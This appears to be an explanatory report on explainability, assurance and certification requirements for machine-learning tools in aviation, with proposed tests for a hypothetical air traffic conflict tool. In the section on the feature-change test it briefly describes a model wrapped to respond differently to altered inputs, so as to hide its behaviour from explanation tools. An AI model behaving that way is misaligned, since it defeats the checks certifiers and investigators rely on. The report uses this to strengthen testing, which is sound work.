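Guidance for certifying large aircraft sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The table shows what the formula requires for each limit. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
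|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure would raise the requirement from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*, or from 1,000 years to nearly 1,600. The hours also count only if the software and the way airlines use it stay much the same. Engineers who retrained the model after 20 years would need a good argument for counting the earlier hours.

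Service experience is an especially poor way to judge a collision avoidance system, because collisions are so rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, the fleet in the table would have a 74% chance of flying ten years without a collision, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that a new system was better than the old one.

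Simulation can supply the hours, but the resulting estimate of how often the system fails depends on how well the simulation matches reality. Conventional software can't meet the billion-hour target through testing alone either, but authorities accept it because developers can trace its code to requirements. EASA's learning assurance would supply some of the missing evidence for learned components.

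### Where accuracy may be enough

Testing is much more practical for advice whose errors do little harm. An analyst can show that a tool is wrong in fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 by checking a representative sample of 3,000 and finding no errors. The conflict tool produces that many recommendations in about a day. If errors appeared, the analyst could collect a larger sample and estimate the error rate.

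Because errors can cluster, the sample also has to cover each important type of traffic. At 2,000 heavy climbs a year, collecting 3,000 would take 18 months. The provider could still decide that good test results are enough for a tool that suggests fuel-saving routes, since a mistake there would usually waste only fuel.

The severity also depends on whether anyone catches the mistake. A bad turn is a minor problem if the controller rejects it, but could be catastrophic if the controller accepts everything on a busy afternoon. A provider that relies on controllers to catch errors should therefore measure how many they catch. Otherwise it may be testing the tool against far too low a target.

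An explanation of how a system works doesn't show how often it will fail. Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS would respond to a false sensor reading, but they needed data on sensors to know how often false readings would occur.

An explanation can, however, reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a dangerous turn can reach the controller only if the tool recommends it and a separate checking program fails to block it. Suppose also that each failure happens at most once in 100,000 hours. If the two failures are independent, both will occur in the same hour at most once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then test each part for 300,000 hours instead of testing the combination for 30 billion. But they can multiply the two rates only if they understand both parts well enough to rule out a shared cause of failure, such as aircraft weight data arriving late.

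## What do aviation regulators ask for today?

A company that wanted to sell the conflict tool in Europe would find plenty of official advice on explaining the tool's recommendations, but very little law. Regulators' publications on AI are mostly guidance or proposals, and most of the rules that bind suppliers predate machine learning.

### What binds a supplier now

The main European documents include binding rules, guidance and proposals. A regulator can refuse to approve a product that breaks a binding rule. With guidance, the supplier can offer another way to show that the product is safe. A proposal takes effect only if it is adopted, and its wording may change before then.

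| Document | Status | What it means for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373, on air traffic services | Binding law | A provider must assess the safety of any change to its system, including the human part |
| CS 25.1302, on flight deck equipment | Certification specification, binding once it forms part of an aircraft's certification basis | Equipment must behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew |
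| The EU's AI Act (2024) | Binding law that reaches aviation mainly through aviation rules | Rule-makers must take its transparency and oversight requirements into account |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | Explainability would become part of a common framework for AI in aviation |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | 19 objectives on explainability |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Extends the framework to Level 3 and to more kinds of AI |

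Existing rules give pilots more protection than controllers. In Issue 02, EASA accepts CS 25.1302 as a valid starting point for AI that assists a flight crew. It finds no equivalent for controllers, because Regulation 2017/373 covers matters such as fatigue, stress and rostering but does not require designers to consider human factors in new equipment. The provider would still have to assess whether the conflict tool was safe, but no specific rule would require it to check whether controllers could understand the tool's advice.

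EASA can also make guidance binding for a single applicant. When a product has a novel feature that existing specifications don't cover, EASA can impose a special condition that the applicant must meet. EASA has said that its first two concept papers "are already being applied to certification projects through special conditions". An explainability objective may therefore be mandatory for the supplier of one cockpit system but still advisory for other applicants.

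### Assurance before explanation

EASA argues in Issue 02 of its framework that explainability is impractical without confidence in the model's performance, so it treats learning assurance as a prerequisite. For example, an air traffic controller gains little from knowing why an AI tool chose a left turn if nobody has established that its turns are usually safe.

For the conflict tool, learning assurance would involve roughly these steps:

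1. The supplier defines the ODD, collects traffic data that represents it and checks the labels. It divides the data into a training set, a validation set for use during training, and a test set that it keeps for the final check.
2. It records which type of model it chose and what that type can offer in the way of explanation. It also shows that it can reproduce the training process.
3. It measures performance on the test set, then checks that the model remains stable across the ODD and robust in adverse conditions.
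4. It converts the trained model for the computers that will run it, which may involve compressing it, and tests it again in case the conversion changed its behaviour.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how badly the model could perform on data it has not seen. One simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a finished model tested on *n* independent cases:

$$R\le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

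Here *R* is the true error rate, *R̂* is the rate in the test, and the statement holds with confidence 1 − *δ*. If the tool makes 10 errors in 10,000 test cases, its test error rate is 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.2%, so the true rate is below about 1.3%. The supplier would need about 1.5 million cases to shrink that term to 0.1%. With the same 10,000 cases, a calculation designed for rare errors lowers the limit on the true rate to about 0.17%, so a certifier needs to know which method the supplier used.

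Either bound describes average performance on data like the test set. If the test set had the traffic mix described earlier, about eight of the ten errors would come from roughly 20 heavy climbs. The tool could meet an overall target of 0.2% and still be wrong in 40% of those climbs. An engineer who examined the ten errors would have a good chance of noticing that most involved heavy climbs.

Explainability and learning assurance depend on each other. EASA expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, and acknowledges that the learning assurance process may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough.

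### What engineers, certifiers and investigators should get

EASA identifies four groups who need explanations because of their roles: people who develop AI systems, people who approve them, people who work with them, and people who analyse afterwards what the systems did. The last group includes maintenance staff as well as safety investigators. The people who develop, approve or analyse a system want a detailed view of how it works internally, so EASA covers these three groups together. The examples in the table are invented.

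| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone except end users who needs explainability, with their roles and expertise | Developers, the approving authority, investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | Investigators need to see how a predicted climb affects the advice |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document the explanation methods | Attributions across many cases, and counterfactuals for one recommendation |
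| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the output | "71%" |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD | An alarm when heavy climbs become much more common |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | An alarm when predicted climbs differ too much from actual ones |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | An alarm below 60% |

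Explanations that meet the needs identified under EXP-02 should at least help people connect inputs with outputs, detect remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour. For example, before any controller used the conflict tool, an engineer checking it for bias might discover that it handles heavy aircraft badly.

Under EXP-03, an explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. For image-recognition networks, EASA mentions methods such as displaying the patterns that most strongly activate part of a network and producing saliency maps for individual images. It calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. That caution is sensible because some saliency maps poorly reflect what a network has learned.

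EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. If heavy climbs rose from 2,000 a year to 20,000, each aircraft's weight could still be within the permitted range, in which case only a check on the distribution would raise an alarm.

A confidence figure can mislead in the cases where people need it most. Suppose the tool reports 95% confidence for 1,000 heavy climbs and is wrong in 400 of them. The monitor that EXP-07 requires would raise no alarm, because it compares the reported figure with a threshold rather than with the results.

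The last objectives in this group, EXP-08 and EXP-09, deal with recording. They do not mention the model's version, but a separate objective on configuration management covers versioning, archiving and retrieval. An investigator should therefore be able to obtain the right model if somebody can establish which version was running when flight A turned.

### What pilots and controllers should get

The objectives for end users begin with EXP-10, under which the applicant decides how much explanation each output needs. Explanations should then be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and relevant (EXP-12), which means that the user can judge from them whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six things that an explanation might contain:

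- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context used in training
- the system's usual way of reasoning, such as the steps it took or the weight it gave each factor
- the parts of the current situation that it took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

The controller of flight A could not read all six items in five seconds and would probably benefit most from the trade-off. EASA presents the list as a starting point, so a supplier could leave the trade-off out.

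Under EXP-13, the applicant should match the level of detail of explanations to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. EASA suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail. This is a doubtful design principle, because people who trust the system too much would then get the least information to help them catch its mistakes. Under a separate ethics objective, however, the system should not create a risk of over-reliance.

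If the system allows customisation, users should be able to change the level of detail (EXP-14). The ARTIMATION experiment gives some support for this, since experts and students wanted different levels of detail.

EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover when explanations should be given. EASA counts what users learn in training as a form of explainability, which it calls latent because they can draw on it later to interpret the system's behaviour. In flight, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more explanation.

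The last two objectives concern the system's limits. Training should include procedures for responding when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its ODD (EXP-18), and users should receive warnings of unsafe conditions early enough to act on them (EXP-19).

EXP-17 is the only objective that addresses whether the explanation is true. Under it, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each relevant output. Issue 02 suggests a means of compliance for most of the other objectives on end users' explanations, but not for this one. It does not define validity or propose a test, so a supplier could argue that an explanation is valid because controllers found it sensible, which would not show that it was faithful. There is no matching objective for the explanations given to engineers and investigators.

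### More authority, more explanation

The operational objectives depend mainly on the AI level. EASA sees no need for new explanations at Level 1A, which covers only augmentation. From Level 1B upwards, it wants applicants to give explanations specific consideration. A Level 2A system cooperates with the user on tasks divided in advance, so it should report what it has decided or done. A Level 2B system works with the user towards a shared goal and may have to give reasons for its proposals. In an abnormal situation, it should also share its diagnosis, including the root cause.

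The conflict tool is Level 1B, but a supplier could sell its climb predictor on its own as a Level 1A product. EASA's examples of Level 1A include software that uses AI to analyse climb profiles when a controller checks a climb instruction. EASA would expect no new kind of explanation for the controller from such a product, even though the predictor would still be wrong about heavy aircraft and the mistake would still reach the controller.

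Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators matter at every AI level, and the effort they require depends mainly on the assurance level. For each objective, the assurance level determines whether EASA asks the applicant to meet it, asks the applicant to meet it with independence, or leaves it to the applicant's discretion.

EASA excludes the most critical functions in ground systems as well as in aircraft. In air traffic management, it would initially accept supervised learning only at software assurance levels 3 and 4, on a scale where level 1 is the most demanding. It would accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers, only at the least demanding levels, because methods such as generalisation bounds are less mature for this kind of learning.

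Issue 02 also rules out lowering the assurance level of parts within the AI component, which designers of conventional systems can sometimes do by adding an independent safeguard. The supplier of the conflict tool could still add a program that blocks dangerous turns, but could not use it to justify weaker evidence for the model.

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective on assurance and explanation. They should then determine whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. An applicant could therefore make up for a gap in explainability with a safeguard. This is reasonable if the safeguard is independent, but it would not help an investigator who needed the missing explanation.

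### How the EU's AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Annex I lists the laws covering these products in two sections. The requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as machinery and medical devices. Aviation falls under Section B, and most of the act does not apply directly to products in that section.

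Article 108 provides the link by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the act. These rules cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than copying it, so EASA has some freedom to adapt the text to aviation. Three articles matter most for explanations:

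- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
- **Article 14** requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

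None of these articles requires a faithful account of why a model gave a particular answer. Article 13 comes closest, but an organisation can use a system appropriately if it knows the system's accuracy and limits, even if it doesn't know why the system gave an answer. Article 86 of the act does give people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but not when the system is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a product.

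Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review reported that month, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The start date for an aviation supplier's own duties depends instead on when the EU changes the aviation rules.

### NPA 2025-07: turning guidance into rules

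EASA began that process with rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework that responds to the AI Act, guidance on how to comply with it, rule changes in the areas that Article 108 covers, and rule changes in other areas such as aerodromes. The list of regulations and regulatory frameworks EASA intends to amend has 17 entries, including those on aircraft maintenance, controller licensing and drone operations.

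NPA 2025-07 covers the general part. It consists of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the full title given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An acceptable means of compliance is a method that the regulator has said it will accept, and applicants may propose others. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare for requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2).

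Halldale lists explainability among the proposed framework's elements, alongside technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA told the magazine that it would classify systems by their level of authority, with their effect on safety as an additional criterion. That resembles the approach in Issue 02. In slides from November 2025, published by ICAO, EASA also moved the objectives on interaction with AI from ethics to explainability, and those on over-reliance from ethics to human factors.

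The consultation lasted three months, so it closed in February 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. Without the second proposal, the first would have limited legal effect even if EASA adopted it. When EASA described its recent work to Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second one.

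### Proposed Issue 03: when nobody is watching

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) is the main published account of the draft's opening chapters, but it is a personal blog post, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that EASA calls the ODD, together with the operational domain of the whole system, a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers show that an output occurred within conditions the developer had declared and tested, instead of tracing it to a written rule.

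This is useful for certification because it limits what the developer has to test, but it is much less useful after an incident. Flight C was a heavy aircraft on an ordinary climb, which any sensible ODD for the conflict tool would include. An investigator who confirmed this would know that the tool should have worked, but not why it failed.

For Level 3 systems, mefby describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. That person may have been doing something else and would need to understand the situation quickly, so explanations could matter more than they do for a controller who has been watching the traffic. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring. EASA had already concluded in Issue 02 that a system without an end user needs no operational explainability. Engineers and investigators would still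 need explanations of both the system that acted and the one that failed to stop it.

Reinforcement learning makes those explanations harder to produce. An engineer can compare a supervised model's output with the correct label, but a model trained on rewards has no such label for each action, and may accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later. If it turned flight A early, an engineer would have to work out which later benefit the turn was meant to bring, and whether the reward reflected what controllers want.

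The draft would also give credit for a net safety benefit. According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. EASA would set a minimum level, exclude the most catastrophic failure conditions and have a special board judge each case. This partly answers the argument that strict requirements can lead to deaths by delaying safer technology.

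However, a lower assurance level can reduce what the applicant must do about explainability. If the limits in Issue 02 still applied, the reduction could move an air traffic tool from level 2, which EASA would initially reject, to level 3, which it would accept. The board would need strong evidence of the benefit. Some of it might come from the "shadow operations" that the draft allows, in which a system runs on real traffic while nobody acts on its output. A shadow trial of the conflict tool could reveal bad advice on heavy climbs without endangering anyone, but it could not show how controllers would respond to that advice.

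### The United States, Britain and ICAO

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is a plan rather than a regulation. The FAA wants to work within its existing safety requirements where possible, introduce AI gradually and start with less critical uses. The roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. EASA's November proposal would exclude learning AI from certified systems.

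The two agencies describe the human role differently. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible. EASA also tries to avoid personification in places, for example by using "situation representation" instead of "situation awareness" for a machine, but it predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates". This difference affects what explanations they might require. An AI teammate that negotiates needs to justify its proposals, while the user of a tool mainly needs to know what it does and when it fails.

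The US version of rule 25.1302, which covers large aircraft, already requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously from the crew's point of view and to allow them to intervene. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a learned model could break it by giving different advice in two situations that looked identical to the pilots.

The AI Act does not apply in Britain. The UK CAA has based its approach on five principles from the British government, covering safety, fairness, accountability, people's ability to challenge decisions, and appropriate transparency and explainability. They guide regulators but do not specify how detailed a supplier's explanation should be or how to test it.

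ICAO's Annex 19 and Annex 13 apply whether or not a system uses AI, but neither specifically requires an AI output to be explained. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that they need not copy its model but could share terms, questions and expectations about evidence. It warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested asking applicants whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions.

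Industry standards may eventually bring these approaches closer together. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE have worked jointly on a standard for developing and approving aviation products that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In March 2024, EASA said this work was still in progress and planned to use it when completing its own means of compliance. Such a standard is not binding by itself, but it becomes important when regulators accept it, as they have accepted DO-178C for conventional software.

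### Pilots, controllers and manufacturers

EASA's guidance already covers several things that staff have asked for. It would have organisations adapt their training and ensure that licences take account of AI, which would help with the lack of training that Baumgartner and Malakis described. Its objectives for end users also partly address IFATCA's concern about transparency, but the guidance lacks a test of validity.

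The disagreement over authority is harder to settle. Pilots' associations want people to keep command and the final decision, while Proposed Issue 03 explores operations with no human present. Even at Level 2B, EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights. The associations oppose removing the second pilot, and perfect explanations from a virtual co-pilot would not resolve that objection, because they value the second pilot partly as someone who can take over if the first becomes ill.

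Boeing and Daedalean have helped EASA test its ideas, Boeing on an automatic taxiing system and Daedalean on visual landing guidance. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some certification applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people can inspect the stored facts and rules. This is close to what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

Applicants who use knowledge-based AI will also have to meet the new requirements. According to mefby, EASA distinguishes this kind of AI from conventional programs, in which engineers write every rule, because its reasoning engine draws its own inferences. An investigator could read every rule the engine used and still have to work out why it combined them as it did.

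## What could a testable explanation standard contain?

EASA wants explanations to be clear and relevant, but nobody can test for either quality without first deciding who will use the explanation, for what purpose, and how to tell whether it worked. The explanation "levels blocked" may be all a controller needs, but an engineer couldn't tell from it what to repair.

A testable standard could start from the definition of understanding in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French and Canadian research programme DEEL. Its contributors include engineers from Airbus, Thales and the French railways. According to the paper, people understand a system when they can work out how it will behave without trying it. A tester can check this by asking people to predict what the system will do. The paper also says that whether an explanation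 is complete depends on its purpose. For example, nobody needs general relativity to predict the path of a falling ball.

### Published building blocks

The closest thing to a ready-made scale is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in March 2022. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard has five levels for each stakeholder group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

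In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they helped to write, so the final text may differ in detail. The draft covers users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table gives their abridged levels for robots.

| Level | For end users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
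| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels are testable because an assessor only has to decide whether each feature is present. But a robot could log false reasons and still appear to reach level 4 for investigators. The draft's definition of transparency rules this out by requiring honest information, but the abridged levels don't test for honesty. They also don't require anyone to keep the model, so investigators could have a well-presented log and still be unable to replay a decision.

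The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a more general approach. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out its four principles:

- The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- The intended audience can understand them.
- They correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

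The principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the system's process means the same thing as faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision, because a tool can give a false reason for good advice or accurately explain bad advice. They set no pass marks, and at the time researchers were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of explanations.

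The most recent of these documents is TS 6254, which the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published in September. It describes methods for meeting different groups' explainability objectives and includes a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not expected soon.

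Delseny and colleagues deal more directly with certification, but they end their chapter on explainability by asking when an explanation is acceptable, how to measure confidence in it and how to investigate an accident that involves machine learning. They also write that concrete methods for proving an explanation correct were still lacking.

### Requirements for four audiences

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the investigator as people in aviation who could need explanations. Neither this list nor IEEE's includes the safety manager, who has to judge whether an organisation can keep using a tool.

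The next table includes the safety manager and applies to the conflict tool. All its entries are invented.

| | End user | Safety manager | Certifier | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there a reason to reject this advice? | In which traffic does the tool go wrong, and what should we change? | Does the tool rely on sensible inputs throughout its ODD? | What produced this advice, and what would have changed it? |
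| Time allowed | 5 seconds | 5 working days | 3 months | 1 year, with the records secured within a day |
| Content | The turn, the resulting separation and any aircraft that block a level change | Error rates by type of traffic, and the inputs that most affect the advice in each | The influence of each input, and the tool's known weaknesses | The recorded case, the model version and the results of changing the inputs |
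| Faithfulness demanded | Every circled aircraft must have affected the advice | Good enough to show staff where to look | Named inputs must affect the advice much more than unnamed ones | Replay must confirm each claimed cause |
| Evidence of compliance | Prediction and planted-advice trials | Staff find a fault that testers have hidden in past cases | Feature-change test | Replay test |

The controller's explanation can leave out a great deal, but whatever it includes must be true.

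### Testing the people who use the tool

Researchers have published versions of the prediction and feature-change tests, and compared how well people perform tasks with and without explanations. The planted-advice and replay tests illustrate what a standard could require, and all the pass criteria are invented.

In a **prediction test**, the tester shows a controller a traffic situation, the tool's advice and the explanation. The tester then changes one or two details, such as an aircraft's climb rate, and asks what the tool will advise now. Phillips and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. The tester changes the details because the explanation may give away the original advice, which a controller could repeat without understanding anything.

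The controller also makes predictions without explanations, for comparison. If the tool recommends a turn in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "turn" will be right 80% of the time.

Suppose 30 controllers each make 20 predictions with explanations and 20 without. To pass, the explanations must raise the share of correct predictions by at least 10 percentage points. A rise from 70% to 80% would pass, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The true margin would probably be wider, because answers from the same controller tend to be similar.

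More detail doesn't necessarily improve the score. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded them. In another experiment, people did best with two kinds of explanation together. Designers therefore have to test the display they intend to sell.

This test would miss a controller who correctly predicts an unsafe turn and then accepts it. A **planted-advice test** looks for that directly:

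1. Testers feed the tool faulty data, such as a wrong aircraft weight, until it produces unsafe advice. The tool also generates the explanations, because testers who wrote their own could easily give the fault away.
2. A panel of experienced controllers confirms which recommendations are unsafe and which are sound.
3. Other controllers handle a mixture of both in a simulator, at a realistic workload. They see explanations for half of the recommendations.
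4. Testers count how many unsafe and how many sound recommendations the controllers reject.

If 20 controllers each received 10 unsafe recommendations, the test would have 100 unsafe cases with explanations and 100 without. To pass, explanations must increase rejections of unsafe advice by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 60 to 80 of the 100. Rejections of sound advice must rise by no more than 5 points, so that a display that makes controllers suspicious of everything does not pass.

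Among the air traffic studies described earlier, the experiment by Borst and colleagues, in which unreliable position data led to faulty advice, comes closest to this. But a trial can only include faults that the testers have thought of, and it has to make errors unusually common. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a controller would have to go through about 10,000 to see ten errors. Controllers who see ten in a day may be more alert than they would be after months of good advice.

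### Testing the model

A **feature-change test** checks whether the features an explanation names affected the output. For the conflict tool, the tester takes 1,000 recorded cases, removes a circled aircraft from each and runs the model again. The tester then restores that aircraft, removes an uncircled one that was about as close and reruns the model. The explanations pass only if the advice changes in at least 90% of cases when the circled aircraft is removed and in no more than 5% when the uncircled one is.

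Phillips and colleagues describe similar tests for image classifiers. In one, researchers gradually deleted the pixels that a saliency map marked as most important and measured how much the classification score changed. In another, they removed the important pixels and retrained the network before testing it again. Without retraining, a network may perform badly on a damaged image simply because it has never seen one. But retraining produces a different model, so a certifier would learn less about the one awaiting approval.

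The test can reject a true explanation. If two aircraft each block flight B's new level, removing only one does not change the decision, although both are good reasons for leaving flight B where it is. The tester would have to remove both to see a change.

The test can also pass a false explanation. Phillips and colleagues describe software that researchers wrapped around a model to make it respond differently to slightly altered inputs, which hid its normal behaviour from explanation tools. The tester should therefore choose the input changes without telling the supplier. Some test cases should also be pairs of real traffic situations that differ in only one important respect, since a model can't detect those as artificial.

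In a **replay test**, someone independent of the supplier picks 300 recorded recommendations at random, retrieves the inputs and model version for each, and runs them again. The system passes only if all 300 runs produce the original recommendation and explanation. If it passes, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the recorded recommendations would fail to replay. The standard would need a rule for cases where options nearly tie.

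A successful replay shows that the records are good enough for an investigation, but a tool can reproduce a false explanation perfectly. The sample would also probably contain no heavy climbs, so the tester should add some.

### Flight A at Level 1 and Level 2

At Level 1, the controller would see the content listed in the end user's column. This would not have prevented the loss of separation with flight C. In the replay, removing flight C did not change the advice, so a display that circled only the aircraft affecting the advice would not have circled flight C. The display could have passed the feature-change test without warning the controller about flight C.

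The end user's column therefore also needs to include the tool's assumptions about other aircraft near the new track. The screen could show "C climbing at 1,200 feet a minute, passes 2,200 feet above". The controller could compare that climb rate with the radar display and see that flight C was climbing more slowly.

At Level 2, suppose the tool sends the turn to flight A itself and the controller can override it. The controller must now decide whether to take over. Delseny and colleagues write that people in this position must quickly grasp the situation, why they have to take over, what problem the system has not solved and what they can do about it. Explaining the model's internal logic may be counterproductive when they have to react fast.

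The Level 2 screen could show "C climbing slower than predicted: stop climb at 34,000 feet". At 900 feet a minute, flight C takes almost four and a half minutes to climb from 30,000 to 34,000 feet. If it levels off there, it stays 1,000 feet below flight A. The planted-advice test should therefore measure how often controllers intervene in time. As an invented example, the standard could require that in 95% of trials controllers give the instruction at least 30 seconds before flight C reaches 34,000 feet.

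The other columns change too. The safety manager now has to study overrides and alarms instead of counting rejected advice. The certifier needs evidence that the alarm works when the tool's own prediction is wrong. The investigator needs to know whether the tool or the controller issued each instruction, and how long an override remained possible. The feature-change and replay tests stay the same because they don't depend on who acts on the advice.

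### Objections to a standard

Suppliers could treat the standard as a checklist. Under the draft of IEEE 7001, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a suitable user manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want the level for each group stated. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the manufacturer also explains why some higher levels aren't necessary. An aviation standard could require suppliers to report the levels, the reasons for not meeting higher ones, and the test scores. Testers would still need new cases for each test, or suppliers would design their explanations around the old ones.

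A standard could also reward explanations that are persuasive but false. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 includes the headings "over-interpretation" and "excessive persuasion" in its annex on concerns and limitations. Measuring user satisfaction would make this problem worse. The planted-advice test counters it, because an explanation that persuades controllers to accept unsafe advice lowers the score. That test would be the most important one to include for tools whose errors could cause an accident.

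Cost is a harder problem. A copy of TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs, according to ISO/IEC, but the trials would cost far more. If each participant spent one day, the prediction and planted-advice tests would take 50 controller-days, not counting the expert panel or the simulator. An air traffic service provider with 12 controllers could not staff either trial.

The supplier could run the trials once for all its customers, and each provider could then replay a sample of its own traffic to look for conditions the trials didn't cover. This would save little for a small provider with unusual traffic, such as an island airport where most departures are long-haul flights. Several small providers could share a trial, or the authority could pay for one. The standard could also exempt tools whose mistakes only waste fuel.

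The last objection is that regulators might set a standard before the methods are ready. IEEE 7001 included levels that depended on unfinished research, to encourage progress. That is reasonable for a voluntary scale, but a mandatory test that nobody knows how to pass would only keep products off the market. A poor measure of faithfulness could do more harm, because suppliers would spend years improving their scores on it.

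Some of these tests are more mature than others. The replay test depends mostly on good record-keeping, so an authority could require it now. The planted-advice test relies on simulator trials, which people in aviation already know how to run. For the feature-change test, suppliers could at first report their results with no threshold to meet, and the authority could set one after seeing how several tools perform. The standard should avoid naming a method such as SHAP, so that suppliers can adopt better ones.

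### One general standard or one for each function?

Winfield and colleagues wrote the draft of IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard. They expected later variants for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles to keep its definitions and make them more precise.

A general standard would give everyone the same terms and test procedures, and investigators could expect similar records from different suppliers. But it could not set sensible limits for every function. For example, a five-second limit is realistic for a controller but pointless for a mechanic who has an hour to inspect a pump. Phillips and colleagues also accept that some AI systems may not need explanations.

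Requirements written separately for each function could be much more exact. For a tool that ranks safety reports, the planted fault might be 12 related reports that the tool has ranked as minor, and the test would check whether the explanation leads an analyst to them. However, authorities would have to write and maintain many sets of requirements, and a new kind of tool might not fit any of them. Suppliers could also describe their products in whatever way led to the easiest tests.

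A combination would avoid most of these problems. The general part would fix the definitions, the test procedures, the records and the way suppliers report results. An annex for each function would set the audience, the time allowed, the cases to include and the pass marks. The annex for conflict tools should include heavy climbs, but whoever writes it might not think of them until a tool has failed on one. So the authority would need to be able to add cases soon after an incident without reopening the whole standard.
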